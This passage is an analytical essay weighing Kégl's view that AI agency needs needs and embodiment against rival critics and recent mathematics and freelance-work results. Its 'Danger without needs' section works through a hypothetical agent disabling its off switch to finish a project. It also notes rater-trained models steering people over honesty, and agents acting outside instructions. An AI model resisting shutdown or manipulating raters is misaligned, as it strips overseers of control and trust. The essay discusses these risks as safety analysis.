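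The forecast that AGI will require rethinking all of computer science dates from the Reuschling episode of 8 October 2025. The heading doesn't identify the speaker, but Kégl wrote in his introduction that the two of them "got somewhere together". The change it predicts is much larger than what Paolo and colleagues asked for in their 2024 paper. They complained about the cost, heat, bulk and power consumption of current hardware, and considered Google's and Huawei's specialized chips promising. Better chips could solve those problems, but the software would still be separate from the machine's physical state.

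Kégl seems to have come to expect less of language models over this period. In November 2023, he expected embodied systems to complement them on the way to AGI. The 2024 paper disputed that simply making them larger would lead to AGI, but still suggested that they could lay the groundwork for embodied agents. In March 2025, he said they would "not lead there", meaning to the singularity. This isn't necessarily a reversal, because he was referring to the singularity rather than AGI, and language models could be a useful component without being enough by themselves. His October 2025 forecast is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. If all of computing has to change, it is unclear how much groundwork a language model on ordinary chips could provide.

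The Reuschling interview was still the newest episode of Kégl's podcast in mid-May 2026. These forecasts therefore predate AI's 2026 results in mathematics and paid work, and they don't show whether those results have changed his mind.

### Danger without needs

Whether Kégl's case implies that language models are fairly safe depends on the meaning of "agency". Neither the 2024 paper nor the podcast notes draw that conclusion. In Kégl's sources, an agent's goals come from having to keep itself going, so a system without needs has no reason of its own to seek power or survival. Engineers also use "agent" for any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, wherever its goals come from. A chess program, for example, wins games without having a stake in them. An agent in this wider sense could be dangerous without having needs, a point made in the title of a forum post, *AGI doesn’t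 need understanding, intention, or consciousness in order to kill us*.

A goal learned in training can produce something like a survival instinct. Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a software project, and it has a 90 per cent chance of doing so if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off. Disabling the off switch would take time and reduce its chance to 85 per cent. If the probability that somebody will use the switch is q, leaving the switch alone gives the agent a chance of 0.9 × (1 − q). This is less than 0.85 when q is above about 6 per cent, so the agent then does better by disabling the switch, even though it has no body to maintain and no fear of death. Real systems may not calculate like this, but training that rewards finished projects could favour the same behaviour.

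Such goals can also arise without anyone choosing them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organization LawZero, calls this "learned implicit agency". A model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives too. Training on people's ratings then rewards answers for their effect on the raters, which can favour steering people over answering honestly. AI agents have since acted outside their instructions.

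Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more careful proposal for making AI safer by limiting its agency. In *AI Scientists*, he describes machine scientists that produce theories but don't act autonomously in the world. He argues that they would avoid the alignment problem altogether, and he raises the possibility of banning powerful autonomous systems unless someone has proved them safe. But this safety comes from not acting, so it doesn't extend to a language model that runs code and sends emails. It is also easy to lose. For example, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a player once somebody adds a script that plays the top-rated move.

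Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. An obedient model with no goals of its own could still help someone build a weapon, whether or not it has needs.

Ali Hossaini, of the engineering department at King's College London, starts from much the same biology as Kégl but recommends a very different policy. In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), he argues that intelligence doesn't motivate anything by itself. He is more worried about machines that capture energy, maintain themselves and reproduce, as bacteria do. They could spread like an invasive species even if they were quite stupid. One of his examples is a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He thinks a machine like that could do widespread harm if it could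 produce its own replacements. He suggests regulating machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment, and auditing the energy use of digital systems for signs of emerging agency.

Paolo and colleagues want to build much of what Hossaini would restrict. They propose self-preserving agents that would evolve without human intervention, and they judge that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the drawbacks. Hossaini is thankful that such research is obscure. If he is right about the source of the danger, embodied AI could introduce a risk that language models don't have.

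However, his own comparison with viruses suggests that an energy audit would miss some dangerous machines. A virus has no metabolism and is inert outside a cell, so Hossaini doesn't count it as alive, but viruses still kill people. A language model takes its power from a data centre and a company pays the bill, so its energy use might look normal even if it were doing something harmful.

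## How his claims compare with other critics and with the evidence

Many people doubt that language models will lead to AGI, but they disagree about what the models lack. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that AI needs a learned model of the physical world and that engineers can build one. The philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks no program can be an agent at all. Kégl's position is between theirs, and his later notes are closer to Jaeger's.

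### LeCun's world models

In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss what AI would need to help scientists. LeCun is a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, and was previously chief AI scientist at Meta's research division. He says he is putting all his efforts into systems that find an abstract representation of a phenomenon and make predictions within it. He also describes causal world models, which could help treat patients or control robots and industrial processes.

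His design is called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. Suppose a car's camera is filming a junction. A system that predicts the next image in full has to guess how every leaf on every tree will move, which is hopeless and wouldn't help the driver. A JEPA has an encoder, a network that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers. If x is the scene now, y is the scene a moment later and a is the car's action, the system learns by reducing

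‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²,

the gap between the summary it predicted and the summary of what happened. The encoder can leave out the leaves, so the predictor can concentrate on the cyclist. However, an encoder that gives every scene the same summary would make the gap zero and be useless. Developers therefore also train the encoder to keep its summaries rich in information.

Kégl discussed JEPA on his podcast in March 2025 with Paolo and Gonzalez-Billandon. In his notes, "our criticism" of JEPA is that "representation is not objective, it is transjective." *Transjective* is Vervaeke's word for what belongs to the relation between an agent and its world. For example, the same chair is a seat for an adult and something to climb for a toddler. Training an encoder to keep a lot of information does not determine whom the information is for.

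LeCun could answer much of this objection by saying that a rich enough summary of a street could serve different agents, just as walkers, drivers and surveyors can each find what they need on one good map. The objection matters only if the encoder discards something that an agent later needs. This could happen if a child about to run out from between parked cars shows up only as a faint, hard-to-predict flicker of movement, which an encoder might discard along with the movement of leaves.

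In practice, Kégl and LeCun want similar machines. Kégl's own controllers plan with a learned model, and his point about the pixels in a video game is close to LeCun's complaint about leaves. Their remaining disagreement is about when a system gets its goals. A JEPA could learn how the world works first and get its goals later, whereas Kégl's objection implies that an agent's goals shape what it learns from the start.

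### Jaeger's organisms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that a program can't be a true agent even if it runs a robot. He draws three contrasts between organisms and algorithms:

- Organisms are autopoietic. A bacterium builds its own proteins and membrane, and nobody gave it the goal of staying alive. An algorithm's goals always come from outside.
- Organisms are embodied, by which Jaeger means that their symbolic and physical sides are inseparable. Engineers design computers to keep software as separate from hardware as possible.
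- Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. Algorithms exist in a small world, where every problem is well defined.

Chess shows the difference between the two worlds. If a player collapses, a human opponent stops playing and calls an ambulance, but a chess program waits for the next move because its world contains only the board and the clock.

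Jaeger lists seven marks of general intelligence and thinks only three of them can be formalized: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and creating new representations of what one knows. He predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

The first contrast is real, but it rules out AGI only because Jaeger's definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals. A machine could do the full range of intellectual work in pursuit of other people's goals. The idea of a small world also fits a chess program much better than a language model with a web browser. Receiving everything as tokens needn't confine the model to a small world, since people aren't confined to one by receiving everything as nerve impulses.

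Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, build the argument around Vervaeke's question of how an agent picks out what matters. An organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can apply rules of inference, and they hold that this step is not computation. Kégl posted his notes on the paper in January 2024, five months before its journal publication. Within weeks, he and his Huawei colleagues were proposing embodied agents that learn in simulators, though Jaeger wouldn't count such systems as agents.

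The two men talked on the podcast that September. In his notes to the episode, titled *Johannes Jaeger*, Kégl (2024) says Jaeger's work interests him professionally because "tech is becoming organismic." Jaeger stresses how different organisms and machines are, while Kégl was excited that they were getting closer. According to another heading, which names no speaker, computational approaches work, "just not for (all) cognition". With "all" in brackets, the claim allows that computers could do a lot of cognition.

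The same heading also contains the claim that the brain evolved "not to compute but to keep you alive". This argument is weak because the brain may have evolved to keep people alive by computing, just as the heart evolved to keep them alive by pumping blood.

In his October 2025 notes, Kégl calls for rethinking computer science and largely repeats Jaeger's contrast about embodiment. He is still more optimistic than Jaeger, since his approach would require a redesigned computer rather than a biological laboratory.

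### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Other critics question whether language models can reach correct conclusions through steps, an ability Kégl largely grants them. The best-known experiment came from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually, and a simulator checked every move. Three of the puzzles involved swapping two sets of checkers along a row, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who could be left together.

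The fourth was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

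Three discs need seven moves, 10 discs need 1,023 and 15 discs need 32,767. The method stays the same, but each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Both kinds failed completely once the puzzles were large enough, by about ten discs for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't prevent the failure.

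Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that the models could produce only a limited amount of text, and that some stopped deliberately because the list of moves was getting too long. The river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three also had no solution, yet the scoring counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked the models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one.

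The limit on output explains only part of the collapse. If each move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs need roughly 328,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models had. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and the models still failed, though a person working without paper would do no better. Occasional slips could account for some of these failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs without an error, and practically no chance of completing the 32,767 moves for 15.

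The failure on the river-crossing puzzle is harder to explain away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river crossing that needs only 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, while long river crossings are much rarer, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than length.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also accept that performance collapsed but blame the experimental set-up, calling the problem an "agentic gap". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls the Apple results "wrong" and attributes them to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University got similar results, says people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably,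 whether or not they call that reasoning.

Kégl's claims don't depend on Apple being right. Apple's experiment tested reasoning only in the ordinary sense. The puzzles came with the rules, the starting position and the goal, so the models didn't have to work out what mattered, and they had nothing at stake.

### Extrapolating from context

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle view in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that a language model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the prompt steers it to the right patterns. If a prompt says that the plural of "dax" is "daxim" and the plural of "wug" is "wugim", then asks for the plural of "fep", a model will answer "fepim", a word it has probably never seen. This is more than repetition, but they don't consider it evidence of human-like reasoning, and they don't expect the ability to extrapolate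 to improve without limit with more training.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, has a similar hypothesis, which he calls "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval is between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the intermediate text jogs the model's memory, much as muttering helps a person recall a name. His laboratory found that replacing correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of written steps. In another study, 30 to 60 per cent of the steps that openly available models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

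These experiments show that what a model writes may not be a record of how it got its answer. They don't rule out reasoning, since a model might reason internally and write down something else. The researchers could also study only models whose workings were open to them, and the leading companies keep theirs secret.

This view could unexpectedly support Kégl's case. If the prompt directs the model to the right patterns, the person who wrote the prompt has already made many of the decisions about what matters. But a model working on a long task now produces most of its own context by searching, running programs and keeping notes, so it has to select what to look at next without that person's help.

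### Mathematics and paid work

AI's results in mathematics make it hard to deny that models reason in the ordinary sense. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved the problem in one attempt. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another open problem, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, said the proof was from "The Book", the mathematician Paul Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

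In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A checked proof is correct whether or not the model's written steps reflect how it found the proof. Models' scores on set problems have also risen quickly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

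These results are also relevant to reasoning in the second sense, judging what is worth thinking about. At any point in a proof, the model could write down endless true statements next, almost none of which would help complete the proof. A model that finds a new proof has to ignore most of them, and it does so without needs of its own. This weakens the premise that things can matter only to a system that has needs.

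Kégl could reply that mathematics is a small world in Jaeger's sense, and that people still decide which problems are worth solving. OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The reply is partly convincing, but relying on people to choose problems is a much smaller shortcoming than the one he first described.

Paid work is less tidy, because a client who orders an animation or a floor plan never writes down everything that would spoil it, and an agent has to infer much of what matters. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude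 Mythos 5.2* (2026). Agents still fail on more than half of the projects, but the jump within 13 months counts against Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity. It also makes Kégl's forecast that language models won't lead to AGI less plausible than when he first made his case.

Kégl could claim some of the progress as support for his view. An agent doing freelance work opens files, runs software and sees what happens, so it acts in an environment that responds, as Paolo and colleagues had asked for. But the agent doesn't have to keep itself going, so its success is evidence for the importance of acting but not of having needs.

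None of these results bears on reasoning in the third sense, in which the thinker has something at stake. A model doesn't lose income when a client rejects the floor plan. The results also don't show whether models care about truth, whether they are conscious, or whether a situation looks like anything to them.

### Whether the claim can be tested

Defenders of language models can object that a lack that never shows in performance is hard to test and perhaps not worth arguing about. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain away their successes. If a model without needs proves theorems, finishes projects and notices what a careful person would notice, saying that it doesn't care seems to predict nothing.

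Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, wants a model to be right for the right reasons so that people can trust it in areas where they can't check the answer. She doesn't mention needs, but Kégl could use her argument.

In the notes to the Jaeger conversation, the question of a scientific test comes just before the heading "Framing precedes science". If the heading is the answer, it seriously weakens Kégl's position. A framing can suggest what to build, but if no result could count against it, it can't support a forecast about what language models will fail to do.

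His best reply is to make the claim about performance after all and predict that models will do worse than people in situations that nobody specified or rewarded. Suppose a clinic asks a model to lay out a leaflet whose text gives a child's dose that is ten times too high. The brief covers only layout, but a designer who cared about the children would stop and ask about the dose. Researchers could hide hundreds of such errors, make them less and less like anything in training, and compare models with people. If the models did as well as people, Kégl would have to give up the premise about needs or admit that it is a definition.

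If they fell behind, the cause might still be poor training. A better experiment would compare two of the network routers that Paolo and colleagues describe, identical except that one has to keep its own temperature and memory within safe limits to keep running. Researchers would then expose both to a kind of failure new to them. If the router with needs coped better, Kégl would have his first direct evidence. But an engineer could give the other router the same signals as an ordinary reward, without its continued running depending on them. If it caught up, the signals would explain the advantage, and it wouldn't matter whether the needs were the router's own.
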